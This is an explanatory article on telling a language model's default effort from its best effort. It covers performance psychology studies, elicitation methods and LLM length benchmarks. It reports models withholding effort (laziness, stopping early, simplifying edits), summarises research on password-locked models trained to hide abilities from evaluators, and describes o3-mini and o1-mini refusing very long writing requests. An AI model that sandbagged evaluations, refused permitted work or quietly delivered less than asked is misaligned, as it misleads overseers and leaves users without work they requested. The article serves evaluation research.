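# Comparing a language model's default effort with its best effort on the same task

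## How can a test tell what someone can do from what they usually do?

How well a language model does a task depends partly on how a person asks. An evaluator can measure this dependence by giving the same model the same task under two sets of conditions. In the default arm, the model gets ordinary wording and settings. In the elicited arm, the evaluator tries to draw out the model's best work by demanding completeness, allowing more reasoning, providing supporting software, or permitting more attempts. The comparison matters most where a low score would reassure people. If a model fails to break into a test network, its developer needs to know whether it reached its limit or stopped before then.

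The same uncertainty applies to much smaller tasks. In *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, Ma and Liu (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for a 1,000-word analysis of the economic impacts of climate change and got 326 words. The model may be unable to sustain an essay of that length, in which case it would fall short however anyone asked, given the same information, tools and budget. Or it may have withheld effort, meaning that it could have written the rest but did not, whether or not it intended to stop short. Either explanation fits the same 326 words, so reading them more closely will not show which is correct.

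### How a language model produces an answer

A prompt is the text a person sends to a model. A developer can put a system prompt before it, which is an instruction (such as "answer briefly") that applies to the whole conversation and that the user may never see. The model processes both as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its reply one token at a time. At each step, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Software then samples a token, meaning it draws one at random according to those probabilities, and adds it to the text. The model then runs again on the longer text. The reply ends when the software draws a special end token or when the reply reaches a length limit. An essay may therefore be short only because the end token became likely early on.

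A setting called temperature, T, controls how often sampling departs from the highest-scoring token. If token i has the score z_i, its probability is exp(z_i/T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j/T) over all tokens j. If the only candidates are two tokens with scores of 2 and 1, the first has a 73% chance at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5, and 62% at 2. At a temperature of 0, the software always takes the top-scoring token. At higher temperatures, the same prompt can easily produce a good answer on one run and a poor one on the next, so a single run is weak evidence of what a model does, let alone of what it can do.

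Many current models also reason before they answer, generating tokens, often hidden from the user, to work through the problem. Reasoning takes time and costs money, so developers offer settings that control how much a model reasons.

An agent is a model that works in steps. It issues a command, such as running a program or opening a web page, receives the result, and continues from there. This requires a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, feedback or a loop to keep working in. A retry is a fresh attempt at the same task. A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a rule for marking them, and a benchmark score is usually the share of tasks the model gets right. The score depends on the prompt, the temperature, the amount of reasoning, the scaffold and the number of retries as well as on the model, although people tend to quote it as a fact about the model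 alone. Changing any of these settings can change the score of the same model.

### Typical and maximum performance

The psychologist Lee Cronbach, writing about tests for people in 1949 and 1960, divided them into tests of maximum performance and tests of typical performance. Intelligence tests measure maximum performance by asking people to solve problems "as well as they possibly can" (National Academies, *Psychological Testing in the Service of Disability Determination*, 2015). Personality questionnaires measure typical performance by asking people what they would commonly do. Klehe and Latham (2008), in *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities*, quote Cronbach's description of typical performance: "not what the person can do but what he does". In his example, most job applicants can be polite at an interview, but an employer wants to know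 whether they stay polite on an ordinary working day.

Paul Sackett, Sheldon Zedeck and Larry Fogli extended the distinction from tests to work in 1988. Klehe and Anderson's *Working Hard and Working Smart* explains the reasoning. Performance depends on ability and motivation, and motivation consists of choosing whether to work on the task, how hard to work, and how long to continue. A situation brings out maximum performance when it leaves people little room for these choices. They know they are being evaluated, so they attend to the task. They have been told to do their utmost and have accepted that instruction. The period is also short enough for them to stay focused without much strain. The remaining differences between people then mainly reflect ability. Sackett and his colleagues treated typical and maximum performance as two ends of a continuum, so a "maximum" condition is only more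 demanding than the condition it is compared with and may not reach the person's true limit.

Researchers measured both typical and maximum performance in supermarket cashiers. They measured typical performance by the average number of items each cashier scanned, and the number of voided entries, over whole shifts. They measured maximum performance by speed and accuracy during several short timed periods. The two measures were barely correlated, so a manager who ranked cashiers by the timed trials would have learned little about who was fastest on an ordinary shift.

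The correlation was weak partly because some cashiers sped up much more than others under observation. If every cashier had sped up by the same amount, the ranking would have stayed the same and the correlation would have been perfect. Because the gains differed, no fixed correction could turn a typical score into a maximum one. Measurement error also lowers correlations, and a few timed minutes contain far fewer observations than a shift. A later meta-analysis of research on job performance put the correlation at a moderate .42, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, which is a good deal stronger than the cashiers alone would suggest.

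In an experiment published in 2007, Klehe and Anderson tested how being watched changes people's work. They analysed data from 138 student volunteers who spent 90 minutes looking up prices on the websites of two computer-hardware retailers. The task was deliberately dull, and the computers had games and open internet access. Participants worked alone except for five minutes, about 45 minutes in, when the experimenter came back to watch.

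| | First unwatched period | Watched period | Second unwatched period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time on the task | 70% | 82% | 59% |
| Task-related clicks per minute | 9.54 | 10.63 | 7.87 |
| Correct prices per minute | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Efficiency of search strategy (index) | 1.29 | 1.20 | 1.37 |

People produced about a third more while watched than in the first unwatched period and a quarter more than in the second. Their search strategy did not improve, so they were working harder. Scores on a test of relevant knowledge correlated .50 with performance in the watched period, compared with .33 and .25 in the unwatched periods, as one would expect if being watched reduces differences in effort and so makes performance depend more on ability. Watched performance correlated .65 with performance in the first unwatched period and .49 with the second, while the two unwatched periods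 correlated .73 with each other. Effort was not the only factor, since differences in search strategy also helped to explain performance in the second unwatched period.

Sackett later described maximum performance as what someone can produce on demand, so a person's best score on record doesn't count as a maximum either. He wrote that he could make seven basketball free throws out of ten when he concentrated, and that if he once made ten in a row, it would probably be luck. Klehe and Latham criticize several later studies for treating the highest value from ordinary working conditions as the maximum. Other studies measured typical and maximum performance at different times or on different skills, so a difference between them might have nothing to do with effort.

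In their own study, Klehe and Latham had fellow students rate the teamwork of 167 MBA students, using the same list of behaviours for typical performance and for a five-day period of maximum performance. Ability and motivation both predicted the typical ratings, but only ability predicted the maximum ratings.

### A surprise payment before a mathematics test

An observer in the room may make some people nervous as well as raise their effort. In *Measuring Success in Education*, Gneezy, List and colleagues (2017) used money instead, and chose carefully when to offer it. They wanted to know whether American pupils do poorly in international comparisons because of what they know or because of how hard they try on a test that has no consequences for them. Earlier researchers had looked for signs of low effort in the answers themselves, such as blanks, very fast responses and falling accuracy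 towards the end. Gneezy and colleagues point out that these signs are ambiguous, because a pupil may guess quickly because she cannot do the problem. The 326-word essay is also ambiguous, since it could reflect either low effort or limited ability.

Tenth-grade pupils had 25 minutes to answer 25 questions from past rounds of PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds. The researchers assigned pupils at random, by class in some schools and individually in others, to take the test with or without a payment. Each pupil in the paid group received an envelope with $25 in one-dollar bills, or a comparable sum in Chinese currency. The instructions said that the money was theirs, but that they would lose a dollar for every question they got wrong or left blank. The researchers chose this design because a loss makes the incentive more vivid and the promise of payment easier to believe.

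Pupils heard about the money only minutes before the test began. If the school had announced it a month earlier, some pupils would have studied, and a higher score could have meant that they had learned more mathematics. Others might have made sure to attend that day. Because the announcement came so late, pupils in both groups started the test with the same knowledge, apart from chance differences, and the payment could change only how they used that knowledge.

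In two US high schools, 227 pupils took the test without the payment and 220 with it. The payment raised scores by 1.36 to 1.59 questions (0.20 to 0.23 standard deviations), depending on the statistical controls. Unpaid pupils averaged 10.2 correct answers out of 25, according to Gneezy's 2018 registry entry for the trial. Most of the gain came late in the test. In the second half, where unpaid pupils left many blanks, the payment raised the share of questions attempted by about 10 percentage points. Accuracy on the attempted questions also rose by about 4 points, which suggests that the paid pupils were not just guessing more.

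The gain also varied with pupils' predicted scores. Pupils at every level attempted more questions when money was at stake. In the published analysis, those with a predicted score of at least 10.66 got 2.45 more questions right, while those below that line gained 0.76, too little to distinguish from zero. Extra effort raised the scores of pupils who could do the mathematics. Many of the weakest pupils attempted more questions but gained few marks, as we would expect if they were trying harder but couldn't do the mathematics. Gneezy and colleagues estimate that an effect of this size across the country would have lifted the United States from 36th to 19th in the 2012 mathematics rankings. That estimate is a simulation based on two schools that do not represent the nation, and the payment might work differently on the real PISA.

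In Shanghai the payment made no detectable difference. The first wave, in 2016, covered 280 pupils in three schools and produced an estimated gain of about a quarter of a question, well within the range of chance. A second wave in 2018 brought the total to 656 pupils in four schools, and Gneezy and colleagues again found no improvement in the version they published in 2019. Boys in the first wave had seemed to gain 1.13 questions, but the estimate for boys fell to 0.07 when all 656 pupils were included.

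Gneezy and colleagues take the Shanghai result to mean that these pupils were already working close to their limit. That is plausible, but a missing effect is harder to interpret than a large one. Unpaid Shanghai pupils averaged 20.5 out of 25, which left less room to improve, although the strongest school, where this should have mattered most, had the largest gain in the first wave. Money may also have been the wrong incentive. Medvedev, Davenport and colleagues (2024) report that money motivates people more, relative to psychological incentives, in WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) cultures. If that holds for schoolchildren in Shanghai, some of them may have been able to try harder than they did for $25.

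In one respect, a language model suits this kind of test better than a pupil does. An evaluator can give the same model the same task twice, whereas Gneezy and colleagues had to compare different pupils. The model also does not tire, and it carries no memory from one run to the next unless a scaffold stores something for it. However, the evaluator cannot offer it cash and can only change its instructions, settings or software, and a new instruction can change how the model interprets the task.

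## What does the gap between default and elicited scores measure?

An evaluator who runs a model in a default arm and an elicited arm needs a number for the difference between them. Because results vary from run to run, she runs every task several times in each arm and records the share of runs that succeed. Call the two shares p(default) and p(elicited). If the model completes a task in 3 of 10 default runs and 8 of 10 elicited runs, the shares are 0.3 and 0.8, and the difference is 0.5. The elicitation gap is the average of these differences over all N tasks:

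gap = (1/N) × Σ [p(elicited) − p(default)]

On a single task, the elicited score can be lower than the default score, because an addition meant to help the model may hurt its performance. In an average across tasks, these losses offset gains on other tasks.

An evaluator can compute the gap between default and elicited scores for any two sets of conditions, however much they differ. Whether the gap is evidence about withheld effort depends on what the evaluator changed between them.

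### What the two arms must share

The comparison is capability-matched when the model has the same means to do the task in both conditions and the only difference is how strongly it is urged to use them. The evaluator therefore has to keep the model version, task, information, tools, budget and grader the same.

If the elicited score comes from fine-tuning, which means training a model further on a set of examples, the two scores no longer come from the same model version. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, count a fine-tuned model as a new model, though they accept that if very little training brings out a skill, this is indirect evidence that the original model had it. Grading can also distort the comparison, in a way that is harder to notice. If a person marks the answers and tends to like long ones, a prompt that demands completeness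 can raise the scores without improving the work.

Giving the model extra information changes what the gap measures. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, a 2026 paper on models that handle images as well as text, defines two success rates for the same task. "Natural capability" is the rate when the model gets nothing extra, and "intrinsic capability" is the rate when it gets correct answers to the steps the task depends on. The difference measures how much errors in those earlier steps lowered the model's success rate, which has no particular connection with effort.

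A budget is a limit on what the model may use, such as tokens, time or attempts. Two arms can have the same budget even if the model uses more of it in one than in the other. Suppose both arms allow 100,000 tokens, and the model stops after 5,000 in the default arm and 60,000 in the elicited arm. The comparison is still matched, and the difference in token use is what the evaluator hoped to detect. If the software had cut the default arm off at 5,000 tokens, the model could not have done more.

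*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a large gap that came from unequal resources. On CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software security flaws, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. A project called Naptime then put the same model in a new scaffold, and it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% with several attempts. Barnett and Thiergart rightly use this to show that the first test badly underestimated what people could do with the model. But the scaffold accounts for the first 66 percentage points of the gain and the extra attempts for the other 29, so the gain is not evidence that GPT-4 Turbo had been doing less than it could with its original resources.

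Evaluators often want to measure this broader gap. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looks for the most that someone could achieve with a model, and AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists better prompts, internet access, choosing the best of several answers, and teams of models that criticise each other. A malicious user could use all of these, so leaving them out would make the model look safer than it is. An evaluator measuring withheld effort has to leave most of them out or use them in both the default and elicited runs.

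Evaluators disagree about how much information counts as help. METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, published guidelines that let evaluators tell a model general facts, such as the current date and how its tools work. METR calls failures caused by a lack of such facts "spurious", meaning easy to fix and unrelated to the underlying capability. It counts a failure as real if the model lacked a fact or hint specific to one task. This distinction is sensible for estimating what a model could do with modest improvements, but in a capability-matched comparison, both prompts should include even general facts such as the date.

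### Seventeen tasks gained and five lost

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 100 tasks and scores each one as solved or not solved in each arm.

| | Solved in elicited arm | Not solved in elicited arm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved in default arm | 55 | 5 | 60 |
| Not solved in default arm | 17 | 23 | 40 |
| Total | 72 | 28 | 100 |

The score rises from 60 to 72, a gap of 12 percentage points. These totals don't show how many tasks changed between pass and fail. They would also fit 12 tasks gained and none lost, or 40 gained and 28 lost. In the last case, about two thirds of the results would have changed, and calling that a modest improvement in effort would be odd. Evaluators therefore need to publish results task by task, or at least the number of tasks passed in both conditions, only by default, only with elicitation, and in neither.

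The model can do the 55 tasks it solved in both arms, and it does them without any special request. These tasks don't contribute to the gap under pass-or-fail grading, although finer grading might show that the elicited answers were better.

The model may have withheld effort in the default arm on the 17 tasks it solved only in the elicited arm, but extra help or luck could also explain those results.

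The model solved 5 tasks only in the default arm, so its elicited score is not the most it can achieve. The addition may have hurt performance on these tasks, for instance by leading the model to overcomplicate an easy problem. Together, the two arms solved 77 tasks. Comparing that total with the default arm's 60 would be misleading, because the model had two chances at every task and luck alone would have raised the total.

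The experiment does not show whether the model was unable to do the 23 tasks it failed in both arms or could have done them under other conditions.

The 5 losses also raise the possibility that some of the 17 gains are noise. If the addition had no effect on 20 of the tasks, and the model had an even chance of success on each of them in either arm, then with one run per arm it would solve about 5 of the 20 only with the addition and about 5 only without it. That would account for all 5 losses and 5 of the gains, leaving 12 real gains. The addition could equally have fixed 17 tasks and broken 5, and a single run per arm can't distinguish between these two explanations. Repeated runs can, and there are significance tests for tables of this kind.

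With repeated runs, "solved" needs a definition, because the model may succeed in 4 runs out of 10. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses two thresholds. Below the lower one, which is close to zero, success is practically impossible, and above the higher one, the model solves the task reliably. Tasks between the two change cells in a table like this from one experiment to the next. The gap formula needs no thresholds, so the average difference is worth reporting as well as the cells.

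### From a better score to "it could have done that"

For any one of the 17 tasks, the argument against inability runs as follows:

1. The model succeeds at the task in the elicited arm.
2. What the evaluator added supplied no knowledge, method or resource.
3. The task and the grader stayed the same.
4. The difference between the arms is not chance.

The model succeeded at the same task under matched conditions, so its failure in the default arm was not due to inability.

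In *The refusal problem in large language models*, Goedecke asked GPT-4o to print the number of letters in the French name of every integer between 0 and 1,000. The model would object that the output was too long, or give only a sample. It had no trouble with ten or twenty numbers, and by replying "continue" he could take it all the way to 1,000 in blocks of twenty. Goedecke points out that "continue" does not help the model reason. The word contains no French or arithmetic, but using it repeatedly gives the model about fifty replies instead of one. His test therefore shows that GPT-4o could work out the entries, but not quite that it could write them all in a single reply, as he had first asked. To show that, he would have needed a prompt that produced the whole list at once.

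Any of the premises could be false, and how much of the conclusion still holds depends on which one is. If the model also fails the task in the elicited arm, the argument doesn't apply, and the task is grouped with the 23 in the bottom corner of the table.

If the evaluator's change to the setup gave the model help with the task, its success is due to both the model and the help. In an extreme example from Harding and Sharadin, a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model answers correctly, but the prompt contained the answer, so this doesn't show that the model can add. Hints, worked examples and tools raise a milder version of the same problem. Success with these still shows that the model can do the task with help, as with GPT-4 Turbo in its new scaffold, but the model may have failed in the default setup because it couldn't do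 the task without help.

If the task or the grader changes, the default and elicited scores measure different things. Shigemura (2026), in *Learned but Not Expressed*, collected 300 short stories and pieces of practical advice from three models and looked for problems solved by divine intervention, unexplained coincidence or similar means. He found none. When he asked the same models for examples of such solutions, they supplied them in 75 of 90 trials. He concludes that the models have a capability that they do not express by default, which is true in a sense. But he had not asked for such solutions in the first 300 prompts, so the models did not fail by leaving them out. An extra instruction can also change a task in ways that are much harder to notice.

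If the difference between the two arms is due to chance, what we can conclude about the model's ability depends on how often it succeeds. A model that solves the task in half of its runs in each arm can plainly do it, and the evaluator's mistake would be to credit the added instruction. But ability requires some reliability, so a single, very unlikely success in the elicited arm does not show that the model can do the task in any useful sense. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that picks every token at random, with all tokens equally likely. It has a tiny chance of writing a correct proof, but we would not say that it can prove theorems.

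Even when all four premises hold, a gap that isn't caused by inability may be caused by something other than withheld effort. METR's list of spurious failures includes two kinds of withheld effort. One is "laziness", which means doing part of a task and suggesting that someone else finish it, or describing the work without doing it. The other is giving up, or switching to an easier version of the task, with plenty of the token budget left. But the list also includes formatting answers wrongly and mistakenly assuming that a human is doing part of the task. A sentence in the prompt that fixed either of these would produce a gap even if the model had worked as hard as it could in both arms. To find out which kind of failure caused the gap, an evaluator has to read the failed default runs, as METR recommends for every run that falls short of the best possible score. METR describes its categories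 as informed guesses and had not tested them experimentally. Goedecke writes of a model that "doesn't want to" do the work, but whether a model intends to withhold effort is a separate question from whether it does.

### Why failure is weaker evidence than success

The claim that a model cannot do a task covers every possible way of asking. One success refutes it, but no number of failures can prove it, because the next prompt might work. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) says it is now widely accepted that tests put a lower bound on capability but not an upper bound. Barnett and Thiergart add that evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited a model's best performance.

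In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and their colleagues (2024) fine-tuned language models to hide some of their abilities unless the prompt contained a password, so they knew in advance which abilities were hidden. An evaluator without the password could test such a model under both default and elicited conditions, see it fail both times and wrongly conclude that it lacked the skill. Greenblatt and Roger found that fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to recover the hidden ability in full. When they could score answers but had no demonstrations, reinforcement learning (training that rewards high-scoring answers) still often worked. They warn that these methods may be unreliable for skills that no human can demonstrate well.

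The gap also doesn't show a fault that both arms share. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested analogical reasoning, reflective reasoning, word prediction and grammar judgements with more and less demanding evaluation methods. The more demanding methods gave lower scores, and the difference was largest for models with fewer parameters and less training data. If both arms use a format that a small model can't handle, telling it to try harder won't change its score. The evaluator would then find no gap and might wrongly conclude that the model had already shown everything it knew.

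Repeated failure is still some evidence that an ability is missing. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, discusses two examples from psychology. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at a puppet show in which an unsupported object floats, so the dropping probably reflects poor control of their hands. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Firestone thinks this result makes it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language, because the failure persisted after the researchers had removed an obvious obstacle.

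A failure under elicitation is stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability when the elicitation was more likely to work. *A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation* proposes treating such judgements as updates of probability, with explicit allowance for factors that affect performance but not ability. Suppose an evaluator starts out thinking it equally likely that a model can or cannot do a task, and her elicitation method has an 80% chance of bringing out the ability if the model has it. After a failure, the probability that the model has the ability is (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1), or about 17%. If her method had only a 20% chance of working, the same failure would leave the probability at about 44%, slightly below the initial 50%. A genuine success raises it to 100% in either case.

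Evaluators rarely know whether their method works four times in five or one time in five. As a partial check, METR suggests testing the method on password-locked models and counting how often it recovers abilities that someone has deliberately hidden. METR also asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically, and ideally would have a second team try to improve it. These checks make it more credible that a model lacks an ability, but they don't prove it. They are even weaker evidence that the model was making an effort, because a password-locked model can fail in both the default and elicited conditions without using its ability in either.

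### The gap depends on the default

The gap depends on which condition is used as the default, even if the elicited condition stays the same. Suppose a model solves 40 out of 100 tasks with reasoning off, 60 with reasoning on, and 72 with reasoning on and a prompt that demands completeness. An evaluator who uses the first condition as the default will report a gap of 32 points, and one who uses the second will report 12. Both are correct, but the 32-point gap combines the effects of turning on reasoning and demanding completeness, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the completeness demand. An evaluator could get an even larger gap by using a default system prompt that asks for brief answers.

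Published work often omits the settings a reader would need to interpret a score. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue in *Frontier Lag* that a claim about a model's capability that leaves out the elicitation conditions is a claim about only one testing configuration. They audited academic evaluations of language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding. Among the full-text papers on reasoning models, only 21.2% reported whether reasoning was switched on.

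The right default depends on the purpose of the comparison. A default arm meant to measure what ordinary users lose by asking in the ordinary way should copy the product they use, including its system prompt and standard reasoning-effort setting. A developer checking whether an automated test was too easy on its model should use the conditions of that test. In either case, the default arm measures a mixture of what the model can do and what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) calls these capabilities and propensities, and reports that using both predicts performance better than using capabilities alone.

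The elicited score is also an average over runs. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) distinguishes average performance from the upper bound a model can reach, and notes that only the average requires large samples. A model might succeed once in ten elicited runs on a very hard task, which would add only 0.1 to the gap on that task. But that one success, if genuine, would matter a great deal to someone worried about what the model can do at its best.

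### One ability or many?

The four-premise argument concludes that the model could have done the task, and philosophers distinguish several meanings of "could". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives the example of a tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racket. Her training gives her the general ability to serve, but she lacks the specific ability because she can't serve here and now. The entry also separates global abilities, which someone can exercise in a wide range of circumstances, from local ones, which need particular conditions such as still air and a good court.

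One objection to the comparison is that completing a task after an ordinary request and completing it after a forceful one may be different abilities. If so, a model that has only the second fails in the default arm because it lacks the first, not because it withheld anything. Some definitions of capability support this objection. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) says that a model has a capability if its average performance, over a range of questions and prompts, stays well above a baseline and changes little when the wording changes slightly. A model that finishes a task only in response to one special sentence would not meet this definition, although the paper would call the skill "latent" and distinguish it from skills that are absent and need training.

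Harding and Sharadin imagine a man called Kevin who can tell Ming vases from forgeries but makes mistakes when the room is dim or something distracts him. He has the same ability in a dim room as in a bright one, but the lighting affects whether he shows it. They treat the prompt, the sampling method and the scaffold as background conditions, like the lighting. On their conditional account, a model is able to do a task if there is some set of background conditions in which it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries".

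In the sense used here, a model tries to do a task when its output is best explained as being directed at that task. This does not require the model to have a mind. One test is to alter the input. If the model is adding 23 and 34, changing 23 to 24 should change its answer, but changing "23 + 34" to "the sum of 23 and 34" should not. The test also excludes prompts rigged to produce success, because a model told to output 57 will keep doing so when the numbers change.

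The same test can help interpret GPT-4o's 326-word answer to a request for 1,000 words. An evaluator could ask for 300, 600, 1,000 and 2,000 words on the same subject. If the essays all came out at about the same length, the requested length would not help explain the output, and the 326 words would not count as a failed attempt at 1,000. If the essays grew with the request but always fell short, it would be more natural to say that the model was trying to reach the requested length and failing. Harding and Sharadin would discard the runs in which the model was not trying and judge its ability on the rest.

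A generous evaluator could argue in a circle, excusing every failure as a lack of trying. Harding and Sharadin ask evaluators to set the test in advance, and they advise caution about a model that tries on only a narrow range of questions. They also admit a harder problem. Suppose developers trained a model so thoroughly that no prompt could get it to attempt hate speech. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet most people would say the training had removed the ability.

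"Trying" in this sense also differs from effort. Harding and Sharadin say that showing a model solved examples can get it to try the right task, while asking it to reason step by step raises its chance of success once it is trying. A model that answers a hard problem without working through it may be trying to answer correctly and still doing less work than it could. Their account can accommodate this because it looks for the best background conditions, not just any in which the model tries. But an evaluator can't identify withheld effort just by sorting attempts from non-attempts.

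Despite this reply, general and specific ability remain distinct. If a model completes a report only when the prompt demands completeness, it had the general ability to write the report even when it failed by default. A customer whose software always sends the same fixed prompt cannot add that demand, so the default score is the one that matters to her. Harding and Sharadin accept that evaluators may need to assess a "deployment-specific" ability with such conditions held constant. Someone assessing what a determined attacker could do with the same model should use the elicited score and expect the attacker to find better prompts than the evaluator did.

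## What happens when a model is told to be complete?

The simplest way to try to elicit a model's best effort is to add one instruction to an ordinary prompt. If the prompt asks the model to explain five topics, the evaluator might add "cover all five in full, and do not stop early". This instruction contains no facts about the topics and no method for explaining them, and the model, tools, budget and grader can all stay the same. This makes it easier to keep capability equal across the two conditions than when the evaluator adds a scaffold or extra attempts.

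The evaluator still needs a way to score completeness. When the prompt lists parts, she can count how many appear in the answer, although a part may appear only as one empty sentence. Requiring every part is a much harsher test than counting the share of parts present. Ma and Liu calculate that a model with a 90% chance of following any one instruction will follow all of five instructions 59% of the time, and all of ten only 35% of the time, if its errors are independent. Such a model would fail most ten-part tests even if it had no tendency to stop early.

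Counting words requires no judgement, but padding raises the count. An evaluator can also check for required content, using keywords or a list of facts that a full answer should contain, or show a judge two answers side by side without revealing which condition each came from. Comparison helps because a judge who sees only one answer may not notice what is missing. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge answers that a trivial writing rule had shortened. The shortened answers scored 3.5% lower when the judge rated each answer alone, and 23.4% lower when it saw them next to the full versions.

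### 326 words by default, 988 with an instruction

In the comparison that produced the 326-word essay, Ma and Liu tested GPT-4o and a DeepSeek reasoning model on three prompts. The first asked for an explanation of the foundations of quantum mechanics and listed the topics to cover. The second asked for at least eight challenges in aligning AI with human values, and the third for the 1,000-word analysis of climate change. In the default arm, the models answered at a temperature of 0. In the elicited arm, Ma and Liu added a system instruction to be as detailed, exhaustive and lengthy as possible, and raised the temperature to about 0.7.

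| Model and task | Words, default | Words, elicited | Keyword coverage, default | Missing from the default answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, quantum mechanics | 313 | 552 | 0.70 | 2 of 5 topics |
| GPT-4o, list of challenges | 299 | 269 | 0.90 | 3 of 8 items |
| GPT-4o, 1,000-word essay | 326 | 988 | 0.40 | About two thirds of the length |
| DeepSeek, quantum mechanics | 152 | 414 | 0.30 | Some topics |
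| DeepSeek, 1,000-word essay | 130 | 712 | 0.20 | 87% of the length |

The essays give the clearest result. GPT-4o wrote 988 words on the same subject in a single reply, so it could write an essay of about that length. DeepSeek's model wrote more than five times as much as before but still fell 288 words short.

On the list task, GPT-4o's "detailed" answer was 30 words shorter than its default one. Ma and Liu conclude that the model ignored the instruction. That may be right, but they do not report how many challenges the shorter answer contained, and eight brief ones would be more complete than five long ones. They give keyword coverage and missing parts only for the default answers, so their experiment measures the difference in length but not in completeness. Keyword coverage can also overstate completeness. A list missing three of its eight challenges scored 0.90, presumably because the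 other five used most of the expected vocabulary.

The bigger problem is that Ma and Liu raised the temperature when they changed the instruction. They did this deliberately, because they thought a model might stay brief unless randomness let it expand. If they are right, some of the 662 extra words in GPT-4o's essay came from the temperature rather than the instruction to be exhaustive. Three prompts, with one word count per condition, are too few to tell how many.

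A clean version would run each prompt with and without the instruction at both temperatures, so that the instruction's effect could be measured by comparing runs at the same temperature. It would use dozens of prompts and run each several times under each condition. A grader who did not know which condition produced each answer would mark it against a list, written in advance, of the parts it should contain. The instruction would also drop the word "lengthy", because the quantum prompt set no length. Asking for a long answer adds a requirement, which a model could meet by padding.

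Ma and Liu hypothesise that developers caused the brevity by training models on human ratings that penalised long-winded answers, but they do not test this. They also write that the models "choose not to" produce long text, which word counts cannot show.

### Requests for thousands of words

*LIFEBENCH* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a much larger benchmark, casts some doubt on how typical the 326-word essay was. It gave 26 models 360 writing tasks in English and Chinese, each with ten target lengths from 16 to 8,192 words. It defines length deviation as LD = (words written − words requested) / words requested. When the request is for an exact length, the score is 100 × exp(5 × LD) if the answer is too short and 100 × exp(−2 × LD) if it is too long, so a short answer loses more than a long one that misses by the same amount. GPT-4o's 326 words would score about 3 and its 988 words about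 94. An essay that overshot by as much as the 326-word one fell short would score about 26.

Multiplying the average deviations by the targets shows roughly how much two of OpenAI's models wrote in English:

| Words requested | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 560 | 520 |
| 1,024 | 950 | 1,080 |
| 2,048 | 1,110 | 2,190 |
| 4,096 | 1,020 | 4,260 |
| 8,192 | 980 | 1,640 |

When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for 1,024 words, it averaged about 950 without also being asked to be thorough. Ma and Liu got close to that length only in their elicited arm. Zhang and colleagues used a temperature of 0.8, near the 0.7 of that arm, so temperature may still explain why the default essay was short. The topic or the wording could also explain it, since the benchmark told the model that the text must equal the target length, which is firmer than asking for "a 1,000-word analysis".

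Once the requested length passed about 1,000 words, asking for more made almost no difference to GPT-4o's output. By Harding and Sharadin's test for trying, which is whether the output changes with the request, these answers would not count as failed attempts to write 8,192 words. The benchmark had no condition designed to elicit GPT-4o's best effort, so we can't tell from it whether the model was unable to write more in one reply.

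The o3-mini model kept close to the target up to 4,096 words, but when the target doubled to 8,192, its average output fell by more than half, to 1,640 words. We cannot infer that it was able to write 8,192 words, but it could evidently write more than 1,640, because it had written over 4,000 on the same kinds of task.

Much of that drop came from refusals. Zhang and colleagues searched the answers for phrases such as "I'm unable to" and "exceeds the capacity". They counted a matching answer as a direct refusal if it had fewer than 100 words, and as a refusal with an attempt if it was longer. Rates of both were negligible for targets up to 1,024 words and stayed under 5% for most models at 4,096. At 8,192 words the average rate passed 10%, and the rate for o1-mini and o3-mini was close to 50%. A typical reply from o3-mini was "I'm sorry, but I won't be able to produce an output that long."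 o1-mini more often said that the piece was too long for one response and then wrote an opening section. Meta's Llama models had the lowest rates.

The rates are rough because the search for phrases misses models that stop early without saying so, as GPT-4o did with its list of five challenges. The search could also count a long story as a refusal because a character says "I'm sorry". Zhang and colleagues suspect that safety training taught some models to decline long requests they could have met, although they also found refusals in a base model, which has had no such training.

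Some of the shortfall looks more like inability. When Zhang and colleagues asked models to state the length of their own answers, the stated lengths were closer to the requested length than the actual lengths were. One model, GLM-4-9B-Chat, gave the requested length even when its answer was far shorter. A model that can't detect when its answer is too short will struggle to follow an instruction to keep going until it reaches the target.

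On shorter jobs, models rarely refuse outright and more often fail by completing only part of the task. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested models on document editing and found that they carried out 93.8% of instructions fully or partly, but in roughly one step in six they completed a simplified version of the edit. Without a comparison condition that elicits the models' best effort, the high compliance rate isn't enough to support the conclusion the paper draws from it, that models make genuine best-effort attempts. Models that were withholding effort could also produce simplified edits.

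### "Do not use any commas in your response"

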